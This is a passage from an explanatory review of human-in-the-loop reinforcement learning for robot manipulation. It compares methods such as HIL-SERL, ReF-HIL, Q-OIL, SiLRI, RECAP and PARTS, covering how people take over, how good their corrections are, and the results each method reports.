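The operator spends a little over 25 minutes actively teaching and about 72 minutes standing by. If the operator controlled the arm for only 10% of its motion, active teaching would fall to about 14 minutes, but the total time would stay the same. The operator can do little else while standing by, since the arm may need help at any moment and the waits between attempts are short.

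These figures don't include installing the cameras and software, learning to use the mouse, or testing the result. Setup can take longer than training, as it did for the University of Washington group that used SERL.

The memory-card task also has a scripted reset, but for the timing belt, a person reset the scene by hand. That run produced 108,000 transitions in attempts of at most 200 steps, so it required at least 540 resets. Every attempt in the Jenga task lasted 20 steps, so 10,000 transitions correspond to 500 attempts. A person had to prepare the tower and mark the outcome each time.

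### HIL-SERL as a baseline in later studies

Other groups have had mixed results with HIL-SERL. It reached a perfect score on all six tasks in the AutoSERL study by Liu and colleagues, but rarely succeeded in moving a sandbag in Mo and colleagues' tests. In Lin and colleagues' tests of UniIntervene, its results averaged 81% and ranged from 60% to 90%.

Its worst results come from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*. They gave every method the same 20 demonstrations per task and tested each final policy 60 times without human help. SiLRI is the method that adjusts how closely the policy follows the person.

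| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, reversing the original study's result, most likely because HIL-SERL had not finished learning. An imitation policy can use a correction immediately, whereas HIL-SERL needs value to spread back from rare successes. Luo, Wang and colleagues checked this process in the cable task by comparing their critic with a version that lacked guidance from human successes. After about five minutes, the version without guidance greatly underestimated the value of the early steps of a successful attempt. Its average error was 0.65,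 compared with 0.14 for the full system.

Time is probably not the whole explanation. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and the original memory-card run contained only 53 minutes of motion. The way people took over may also have mattered. In the ReF-HIL study, operators could make a brief correction or keep control until the task was done. ReF-HIL learns from attempts that operators finish, but HIL-SERL's designers advise against finishing the task for the robot. If operators also finished many attempts during the HIL-SERL runs, this may have inflated HIL-SERL's value estimates.

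The researchers also had to adapt HIL-SERL's published code to a different robot, and a team usually knows how to tune its own system better than someone else's. They report how much results varied between batches of tests, which does not show how much a second training run would have differed. HIL-SERL's perfect scores therefore show what its developers could achieve on their own equipment, and another laboratory should not expect the same result without some tuning.

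### How ReF-HIL uses human data

ReF-HIL trains a second critic on successful human actions and on attempts that ended in states the operator marked as unrecoverable. This critic's estimates set a minimum for the main critic's. If the second critic gives a human-like action a value of 0.6 and the main critic gives it 0.4, training raises the lower estimate. If the main critic's estimate is 0.7, training leaves it unchanged, because the robot may have found a better way to continue. When a person takes over, the program also ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below the human-like action.

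A "fence" then keeps the policy near actions that people have taken. Inside the fence, the policy can choose the action the critic values most, with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, an action's value falls as it gets farther from the human-like action. Luo, Wang and colleagues tried adding an imitation penalty inside the fence in the cable task. After about 70 minutes, that version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the original, though each figure comes from a single training run.

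The guidance for the critic helped on all five tasks. Without it, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47%. The fence helped on four tasks, but the robot did slightly better at fitting the gear without it, succeeding in every trial. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a fence can hinder the robot when a task needs only small adjustments and the human corrections are inconsistent.

### Predicting takeovers with a robot hand

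Taking over is harder when the robot has many fingers. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin and colleagues used a 3D mouse for the arm, a sensor glove for the 16-joint hand and a foot pedal to switch control. The operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's at the moment of takeover, so copying it directly would make the fingers jump and might drop the object. The program therefore applies only the operator's movements since the takeover:

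joint command = robot's joint angle at takeover + change in the glove's reading since then

If a robot finger is bent at 40 degrees and the glove's reading changes from 10 to 15 degrees, the finger moves to 45 degrees.

WHIRL starts with a frozen cloned policy and learns residual corrections to it. Random changes to 16 separate joints would usually ruin a grip, so the residual for the hand has only three numbers, each of which moves several joints together.

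WHIRL also trains a model to predict one step ahead, including the reward, whether the attempt will end and whether the operator will take over. The policy's training objective subtracts 0.4 times the predicted probability of a takeover. If two grips look equally good but one has a 60% chance of triggering a takeover and the other 10%, the first scores 0.2 lower. Operators usually step in before the object falls, so a takeover gives an earlier warning than the failure.

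RLIF puts takeovers into the reward, but Yin and colleagues deliberately keep them out of both the reward and the critic. A predicted takeover partly reflects the operator's habits, and the Q-learning update would spread the influence of those habits to every earlier step. In WHIRL, takeovers affect only the policy, and changing their weight from 0.4 to zero removes that effect.

The table shows successes without human help. The middle two columns use the same residual learning without WHIRL's predictive model.

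| Task | Cloned policy | Practice without takeovers | Practice with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Picking up a Lego piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Picking and placing | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pulling a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

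Adding takeovers to ordinary residual learning made almost no difference to final success, although they may have protected the hand during training. WHIRL did better on every task. Its lead over ordinary residual learning with takeovers was statistically significant on the first three tasks, without a correction for the five comparisons. In the drawer-pulling task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%.

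To find the source of the improvement, Yin and colleagues repeated two tasks with the takeover penalty switched off. The robot then needed help for longer, and longer still without the predictive model. In the drawer task, the penalty slowed learning slightly at first, probably because the model had not yet been trained on enough takeovers to predict them well.

Yin and colleagues wrote the version without the predictive model themselves, basing it on the ideas behind HIL-SERL and SiLRI, so these results do not show how the published systems would perform on a robot hand. Their operator took over only to prevent a drop, to keep the robot in its workspace, or after the robot had lost its grip. A more cautious operator would take over in more situations, and Yin and colleagues expect that the system might then need recalibrating.

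## How people teach and what imperfect advice does

A learning program relies on assumptions about its teacher, such as that praise refers to the action just taken, or that the teacher takes over only after a mistake. Researchers often test such programs with simulated teachers who behave exactly as assumed, although real people do not.

### Rewards as hints and encouragement

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 states, and Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning. Participants could teach Sophie only by using a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what a reward was about. Their pay, between $5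 and $10, depended on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. The program could not interpret hints, so if Sophie had just put down the spoon and the teacher rewarded the bowl to mean "take this next", Q-learning applied the reward to putting down the spoon.

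People also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so Sophie's improvement does not explain this. Some said they expected Sophie to learn better from praise. Others may have stopped using negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

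Thomaz and Breazeal then gave teachers a separate way to guide Sophie. Right-clicking an object made the program look for an action that used it. At the start of the game, Sophie can pick up any of five objects or move left or right. If she chooses at random, she picks up the bowl one time in seven, but if the teacher clicks on the bowl, picking it up is her only option. Follow-up studies with about 200 people found that guidance improved learning. Adding a button just for encouragement also made people less likely to use the ratings to encourage Sophie.

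### Late reactions

People take time to react, and the delay depends on the person and the task. MacGlashan and colleagues allowed for 0.2 seconds when they trained the TurtleBot, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over one second worked for its trainers. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a program that treated human ratings as immediate could learn worse than it did without them. A program that allowed for random delays still learned well, even when the delays differed from those it was set up to expect. A program can also pause after every action to wait for a rating, but not while a robot arm is swinging a ball towards a cup.

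When a person takes over late, the recording shows how to escape from trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using a program as the expert and the same amount of expert data each time. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

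Some people supervising simulated cars responded late without being asked to, either because they did not react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. Such delays are a serious problem for EIL, which treats a teacher's silence as approval. On a simulated highway, EIL's policy crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85% of tests for HG-DAgger.

Zhu and colleagues' method, LfDI, asks teachers to grade how late each takeover was, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash that the teacher could no longer prevent. The program then compares stretches of driving. It must give a higher penalty to a stretch that led to a takeover than to one that did not, provided the teacher was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. On the highway, this cut the failure rate to 34%, although the car drove slightly more slowly. The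 benefit was smaller at a roundabout and an intersection.

### Tired and inconsistent teachers

Evidence on fatigue is mixed. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people tend to give less positive feedback over time. Thomaz and colleagues had also expected feedback to decline, but Sophie's teachers rewarded more of its actions as training went on. In interviews, they said they gave more rewards once they realised their feedback was helping. But many stopped clicking on objects to label their rewards, and these labels in fact had no effect on learning. This suggests that people keep teaching when they can see that it works, though these teachers were playing a short game for money, and their enthusiasm may not carry over to someone supervising a robot for several hours.

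How often a teacher gives advice seems to matter less than how consistent the advice is. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied both in a series of experiments and found a large improvement from more consistent advice but little from more frequent advice. When the advice was poor, giving more of it slightly reduced the learner's reward. A learner that always followed advice gained the most from a consistent teacher.

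### When people take over

Some simulated teachers take over as soon as the robot chooses an action much worse than the best one. To find out whether people do the same, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (*Q-OIL*, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The participants, all familiar with remote control, watched the arm through two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those transitions.

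The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its critic to score every moment in the recordings. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but over the preceding steps its chance of a quick success had stopped rising or had fallen. This was true for every participant and every task. In the memory card task, for example, a person might step in after watching the arm hover around the slot for a second, even though no single movement was bad.

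In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people sorted objects while supervising a robot and found it hard to divide their attention. They relied on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, slowing down or returning to areas it had already explored.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a study in which 120 people supervised a real robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. The participants could push the arm at any time to correct it, and they made 3,585 corrections. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole. A model that used several features of the robot's motion over time predicted the corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on what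 the robot has been doing and not only on its current position.

Their results also show that progress is not the same as getting closer to the goal. For most of the movement, the model predicted better without the distance to the goal. This need not conflict with the findings of Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose critic estimates how soon the robot could succeed. An arm 2 cm from its target may soon succeed, or it may be stuck behind an obstacle.

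People's expectations also affect when they step in. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite, that growing trust makes people slower to react. A program that assumes people always use the same standard for when to take over could therefore err in either direction.

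### How good corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by dividing the number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best one. If success takes 10 steps after the best action and 30 after the person's, the score is 3. The average score was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it started. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in most corrections (51.8% to 69.9%).

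One likely reason for the difference is that a demonstration starts from a comfortable position, while a takeover starts wherever the robot got into trouble. More complicated robots make the person's job harder. *ROVE* (2026) introduces a method for humanoids based on the assumption that takeovers vary in quality.

People also seemed to steer towards different solutions than the robots eventually learned. In the same positions, the critic assigned the final policy's actions values at least as high as those of the person's actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A robot that has half-learned one approach and has to imitate the other may end up doing neither properly.

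These scores depend on a critic learned from data, which may undervalue a good strategy that the reference policy rarely used and so make people look worse than they were. But the 30.1% figure fits the real-robot results from Zhao, Jin and colleagues, described below, in which more human corrections sometimes made an imitation policy worse.

### A simulated teacher that watches progress

Developers cannot recruit people for every test of a new algorithm, so Teegavarapu and colleagues built a more realistic simulated teacher. It compares the current value with the value k steps earlier:

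chance of a takeover = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

The model uses one set of parameters, fitted to all the participants and tasks. The best window was nine steps, with δ = −0.158, α = 0.60 and β = 0.38. Because δ is negative, the model responds to a clear setback but not to a mere pause.

On held-out recordings, the model based on progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A model based on single bad actions identified 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. Random guessing at the actual intervention rate scored 8% on both measures. Progress was therefore the best predictor, but it does not reliably show when a particular person will step in.

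A simulated teacher can still be useful if it shows which algorithms work best with people. Four participants trained simulated robots with six algorithms on two tasks, making 48 runs in total. The progress model put the six algorithms in exactly the same order of final success as the human teachers did. This gives a rank correlation of 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. With six algorithms, swapping two adjacent algorithms in one ranking would lower ρ to 0.94. A perfect score is unlikely to happen by chance, but six algorithms are a small sample, and three of them were versions of the same method. The correlation also compares only the algorithms' order, so the model could still predict the wrong success rates.

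### Q-OIL's two critics

If corrections are often poor but usually better than what the robot was doing, the robot should try them without having to copy them. Q-OIL gives each corrected transition a small bonus, which makes the person's action look attractive enough to explore. The danger is that the bonus spreads back to the mistake that caused the takeover. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards these targets:

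Q_task: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_optimistic: r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the policy's next action. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, with a slight pull towards the person's actions. Both critics use Q_task to value the next state, so the bonus never propagates to steps before the correction.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the robot can keep the memory card level, which is worth 0.55, or tilt it. If it tilts the card, a person straightens it, and the resulting position is worth 0.50. The discount factor is 0.97 and the bonus is 0.2, although the researchers used a bonus of 0.025 in most experiments. The table is for a policy that has learned to straighten a tilted card.

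| Action | Task critic | Optimistic critic | One critic with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening the card | 0.97 × 0.50 = 0.485 | 0.2 + 0.485 = 0.685 | 0.2 + 0.485 = 0.685 |
| Tilting it one step earlier | 0.97 × 0.485 = 0.470 | 0.97 × 0.485 = 0.470 | 0.97 × 0.685 = 0.664 |

With a single critic, tilting the card appears to be worth 0.664, more than the 0.55 for keeping it level, so the robot would learn to make mistakes that people then correct. With two critics, tilting is worth only 0.470, so the robot keeps the card level but still learns to straighten it if it tilts.

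Teegavarapu and colleagues saw this failure in a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The bonus also shrinks as the robot practices, because a transition in which the robot straightens the card by itself gets no bonus. If the data contain 10 human corrections and 30 similar actions by the robot, the average bonus is a quarter of its original size. However, long rescues can still inflate the task critic's estimates, as in HIL-SERL, because the second critic blocks only the bonus.

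### Q-OIL's results

In the 48 simulated runs with human teachers, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer takeovers than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn either task within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. The limit favours methods that learn quickly, and HIL-SERL might have caught up if given more steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then trained a real arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL had 10 to 50% higher success rates than the other methods and required almost 30% less human effort. Only one person taught the real arm, and each test had 10 to 20 attempts.

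The method also improved a pretrained VLA on two tasks that required two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, though this test had only 10 attempts per method.

How much Q-OIL helps depends on the teacher's skill. In simulation, HG-DAgger was competitive when the teacher was perfect, since copying a perfect teacher is hard to outperform. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, although its own performance fell with them too.

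### SiLRI's trust in the teacher

Q-OIL gives every correction the same bonus, even though a person may be reliable in one part of a task and unsure in another. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed this difference in 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. The human actions for picking up the knot were similar, but they varied widely where the task required precision. Their method, SiLRI, follows human actions closely where they are consistent and relies more on reinforcement learning where they vary.

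SiLRI fits a model to the human actions that predicts their average and their spread, σ, in each state. It then limits how far the robot's policy can differ from the average:

squared distance from the average human action ≤ 6σ + 0.1

Actions range from −1 to 1. Suppose the policy's squared distance from the human advice is 0.5. If people are consistent and σ is 0.02, the limit is 0.22, so the policy is too far from the advice. If σ is 0.2, the limit is 1.3, so this distance is allowed.

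A separate network enforces the limit by setting a weight, λ(s), for each state. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls towards zero once it does not. The policy's loss is

[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × squared distance] / [λ(s) + 1]

Imitation has 75% of the total weight when λ = 3 and 23% when λ = 0.3. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3, so the robot imitated people at first and then increasingly followed its critic.

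Consistency is an imperfect sign of quality. Two good ways to grasp an object produce widely varying actions, and SiLRI then sensibly leaves the choice to the critic. But if a teacher consistently approaches from a bad angle, SiLRI would keep the robot close to that mistake.

### SiLRI's results

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. For each task, one operator trained all the methods. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. In the knot task, it succeeded every time after an hour, whereas HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered its data.

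The researchers also tested the finished policies with someone moving the object during the attempt. The table shows success rates without and then with this disturbance, from 15 trials each.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 67% → 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
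| Picking up a spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 80% |

To test whether the changing weight λ mattered, Zhao and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 in the bin task. The robot learned just as quickly at first, but its performance dropped as it received more poor corrections. Without any imitation, the robot eventually did about as well as it had with the full method, but took 13 minutes longer.

They also compared two teachers on the block-pushing task. The skilled teacher needed 99 steps on average to finish an attempt, and the unskilled teacher needed 125. After 50 to 60 minutes, SiLRI's average success rate was stable at around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, and its results differed much more between the teachers. With only two people, the experiment cannot separate the effect of skill from ordinary variation between training runs.

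Another group got very different results. In the ReF-HIL study, HG-DAgger beat SiLRI on all five tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block. Neither study compared SiLRI with Q-OIL.

The rules for teachers may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every small mistake made the robot too reliant on help, so they gave their operators a procedure:

1. Complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts.
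2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier on the next attempt.
4. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

The operators could not follow these rules exactly, and the first rule conflicts with HIL-SERL's advice to avoid long rescues. Giving every method the same kind of teaching can favour the method it suits best, even though the comparison looks fair.

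## Advice for large pretrained robot models in deployment

Most of the robots described so far started with an untrained network or a policy cloned from demonstrations of one task. Robots that run a vision-language-action model (VLA) start with much more training. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several types of robot.

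After some further demonstrations of a task, a VLA can often do it some of the time. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own account, reports that getting a VLA to succeed in half of its attempts this way is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. A robot at that stage no longer has to search blindly for its first reward, but it lacks experience of fixing its remaining mistakes. At 95% success, 100 attempts contain only about five failures, which may all have different causes. Advice has to correct these failures without spoiling the behaviour that already works.

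### How RECAP works

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used, is short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It starts with a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task, then repeats this cycle:

1. Robots attempt the task with the current policy. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
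2. A value function learns from all the task's data to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each recorded action.
4. It labels actions with a high advantage positive and the rest negative, except that it labels every human correction positive.
5. It retrains the VLA to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of the input.

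When the robot works alone, the program always supplies the positive label, which amounts to asking for an action of the better kind.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt and a large penalty for a failure. There is no discounting, so in an attempt that will succeed, the value is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns from the outcome of each complete attempt, so a single success provides a target for every earlier step. In Q-learning, by contrast, value spreads backwards one step per update. However, the value function estimates how well the people and earlier policies in the data would do, and the best possible policy might do better. Amin and colleagues accepted this limitation because the method was simple and reliable.

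To calculate the advantage, the program looks 50 steps ahead, or one second at the arms' 50 commands a second:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose a robot making espresso is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. In this invented example, the value function predicts 4,000 more steps, so V is −4,000. The reward over the next 50 steps is −50, and the threshold for a positive label is 20.

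| What happens in the next second | Predicted steps remaining | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grips the handle squarely | 3,900 | −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50 | Positive |
| The robot approaches at its usual speed | 3,950 | −50 − 3,950 + 4,000 = 0 | Negative |
| The robot grips the handle at an angle | 4,300 | −50 − 4,300 + 4,000 = −350 | Negative |
| A person takes over and hesitates | 4,000 | −50 − 4,000 + 4,000 = −50 | Positive, as a correction |

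The angled grip causes no visible trouble until the portafilter does not fit into the machine. But the value function has learned from attempts in which such a grip led to delay or failure, so it predicts a worse outcome as soon as the robot takes that grip, and this drop identifies the grip as the mistake.

Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10% so that the model would favour the fastest behaviour.

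### Why a label improves the policy

The label lets the policy learn from bad actions without imitating them. Suppose the data contain 100 grips, 30 square and 70 angled, and the value function gives a positive label to 24 of the square grips and 7 of the angled ones. A policy that copied all the data would grip squarely 30% of the time. A policy given the positive label should do so about 77% of the time, because 24 of the 31 positive examples are square.

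During training, the program leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the VLA also learns how it would act without one. Comparing the two versions shows how the label changes the action, and the program can exaggerate that change:

new policy ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s)]^β

With β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. Raising β to 2 increases the share of square grips from 77% to 96%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used a β of 1.5 to 2.5 only where it helped.

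Labels also avoid the need to calculate the probability of a particular action, which many reinforcement learning methods require. This probability is hard to calculate for the model, called π*0.6, because it produces a chunk of movements by gradually refining random noise. RECAP instead updates the policy with ordinary supervised learning.

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two alternatives on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same data. One was PPO, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The other was advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions more strongly than bad ones. Policies trained with either method completed far fewer folds per hour than those trained with RECAP. The team could not collect new robot data after every few updates, so they had to limit PPO's updates tightly to keep training stable.

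### Whether corrections deserve a positive label

The fourth row of the espresso table shows the weak point in the labelling rule, which gives a person's hesitation the same label as the robot's best grip. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. In the recordings that Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed, people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to success.

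In the grip example, suppose people add 20 corrections, of which 14 are square grips and 6 are angled. If all 20 count as positive, 38 of the 51 positive examples are square, or 75%. That is slightly worse than the 77% without any corrections. If the value function scored the corrections by the same standard as the robot's own actions, the share would rise to 82%.

Corrections labelled this way therefore help only if they are better on average than the robot's own positively labelled actions, not just better than the mistake that prompted the takeover. Early in training, when the robot rarely recovers by itself, almost any successful rescue may meet this standard, but later it becomes harder. In the T-shirt task, the policy came so close to the expert's speed that people found it difficult to offer useful corrections, and the team used none.

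The assumption is weakest for robots that are hard to control. *ROVE* tested it on a humanoid with dexterous hands, which an operator controlled through a virtual-reality headset and motion capture. After taking over, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adjusted to the robot's pose. HG-DAgger, which imitated everything the operators did, performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

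ROVE scores human and robot actions alike with its value function and labels the top 30% positive. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also did better on average than a version of RECAP that labelled everything positive after the initial hesitation. This supports judging corrections individually, but the two methods also trained their value functions differently, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

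A correction can also be good in one respect and poor in another. *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to the person's action only in the dimensions where corrections are consistent. For example, a person might always lower the gripper to the same height but turn it by varying amounts. BEE averaged 91% success, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a method that trains a small network to refine a frozen VLA's actions. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which describes a model for desktop tasks, adopts RECAP and keeps its simple rule of labeling every human-controlled chunk positive.

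### RECAP's measured results

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because it reflects both speed and reliability. They compared the final policy with the same model before it had learned from any practice on the robot. Throughput more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, which they tested with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. Failures on these tasks roughly halved. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry.

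The espresso and varied-laundry policies learned from both practice and corrections, so their results do not show how much each contributed. The T-shirt and shorts task is a cleaner test of practice because the robots received no corrections. Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

Three robots at a factory had to fold flat sheets of cardboard into boxes, label them and place them in crates. Each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second. Most remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

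This is far more practice than the memory-card robot needed. Even at five minutes each, 1,920 box attempts would take 160 robot hours, while the memory-card task took an hour and a half of training. The box task is much longer and involves flexible cardboard sheets that sometimes stick together.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from an arrangement in which it often left the collar facing down. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took 600 attempts per round and no corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The experiment shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but the results on T-shirts and shorts are better evidence that it can work without corrections.

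People still demonstrated each task, marked every attempt, reset the scene and supplied the corrections. The robot explored only through the natural variation in its policy and what people showed it during takeovers, so it was unlikely to discover a completely different technique.

A test by another group was less favourable. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applied one round of an adapted RECAP to five tasks, with 120 trials per task. RECAP raised average success from 81% to about 86%, but success at packaging phones fell from 79% to 75%. A rival method, developed by the group that ran the test, imitated the robots' own successful attempts and reached 98% on that task after learning from 96 robots. One round of RECAP may have been too few, since box assembly also became slower after its first round in the original study.

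### PARTS: practising only the stages that fail

RECAP's robots practised the whole task, which wastes time if the policy fails at only one or two stages. Suppose a task has three stages, and a robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 40% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of attempts. If each attempt takes 60 seconds, the robot gets a reward about every 333 seconds. If it practises only the last stage, and each attempt takes 10 seconds, it gets a reward about every 25 seconds.

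*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARTS, a system that freezes a fine-tuned vision-language-action model (VLA) and trains a small residual policy for each weak stage of a task. The VLA controls the rest of the task. A person first watches the robot fail and writes a specification for each weak stage, which states where the stage begins, which movements the residual policy can change, what counts as success and how to reset. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the residual policy on, check for success and, where possible, reset the scene.

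In one task, two arms had to sort ten Lego bricks by colour. The VLA had learned from demonstrations with larger bricks, so it often closed the gripper too little. The residual could change only how far the gripper opened, but this correction was useful for each of the ten bricks. A practice attempt succeeded if the arm lifted a brick by 5 cm and held it for a second, after which the robot put the brick down and tried again. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82% of the bricks before the deadline, up from 54%.

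In a harder task, the robot had to open a case, insert two wireless earbuds and close the case. A poor grip on the case made both insertions difficult, so Su and colleagues treated preparing the case as a weak stage too. They found that repeated practice from nearly the same position could produce corrections that worked only from that position. To counter this, they periodically trained new residual networks for the two insertions on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, and success fell without this step.

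Su and colleagues report that complete-task success on the two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%. These figures appear to average the share of Lego bricks sorted with the success rate for earbuds, which implies that earbud success rose from about 10% to 40%, a large improvement that still left the robot failing at that task more than half the time.

The third task was to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. PARTS practised only the insertion, for 29 minutes. The table compares it with other methods that had the same robot time. DSRL chooses the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements. EXPO-FT edits those movements and also keeps training the VLA.

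| Method | Successes in 20 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 10 | 35.8 seconds |
| EXPO-FT | 4 | 41.1 seconds |
| DSRL | 13 | 21.0 seconds |
| RLT | 14 | 24.0 seconds |
| PARTS | 19 | 20.1 seconds |

EXPO-FT sometimes damaged the robot's previously reliable ability to unplug the cable, which illustrates the risk of changing a whole VLA in response to rare rewards. However, Su and colleagues did not allow human corrections during practice, which EXPO-FT normally uses and RLT can use. The five-trial lead over RLT is also too small to be conclusive.

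Nobody had to steer the robot during practice with PARTS, but people still had to help in other ways. Before practice, the VLA learned each task from 100 to 500 demonstrations. During earbud training, a person checked the success labels because the verifier could not reliably distinguish an earbud that was fully in its slot from one resting on top. The person also pulled inserted earbuds out of the case and picked up any that fell on the floor. PARTS reduces the need for a skilled operator, but someone has to specify each weak stage precisely.

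### Company demonstrations and commercial use

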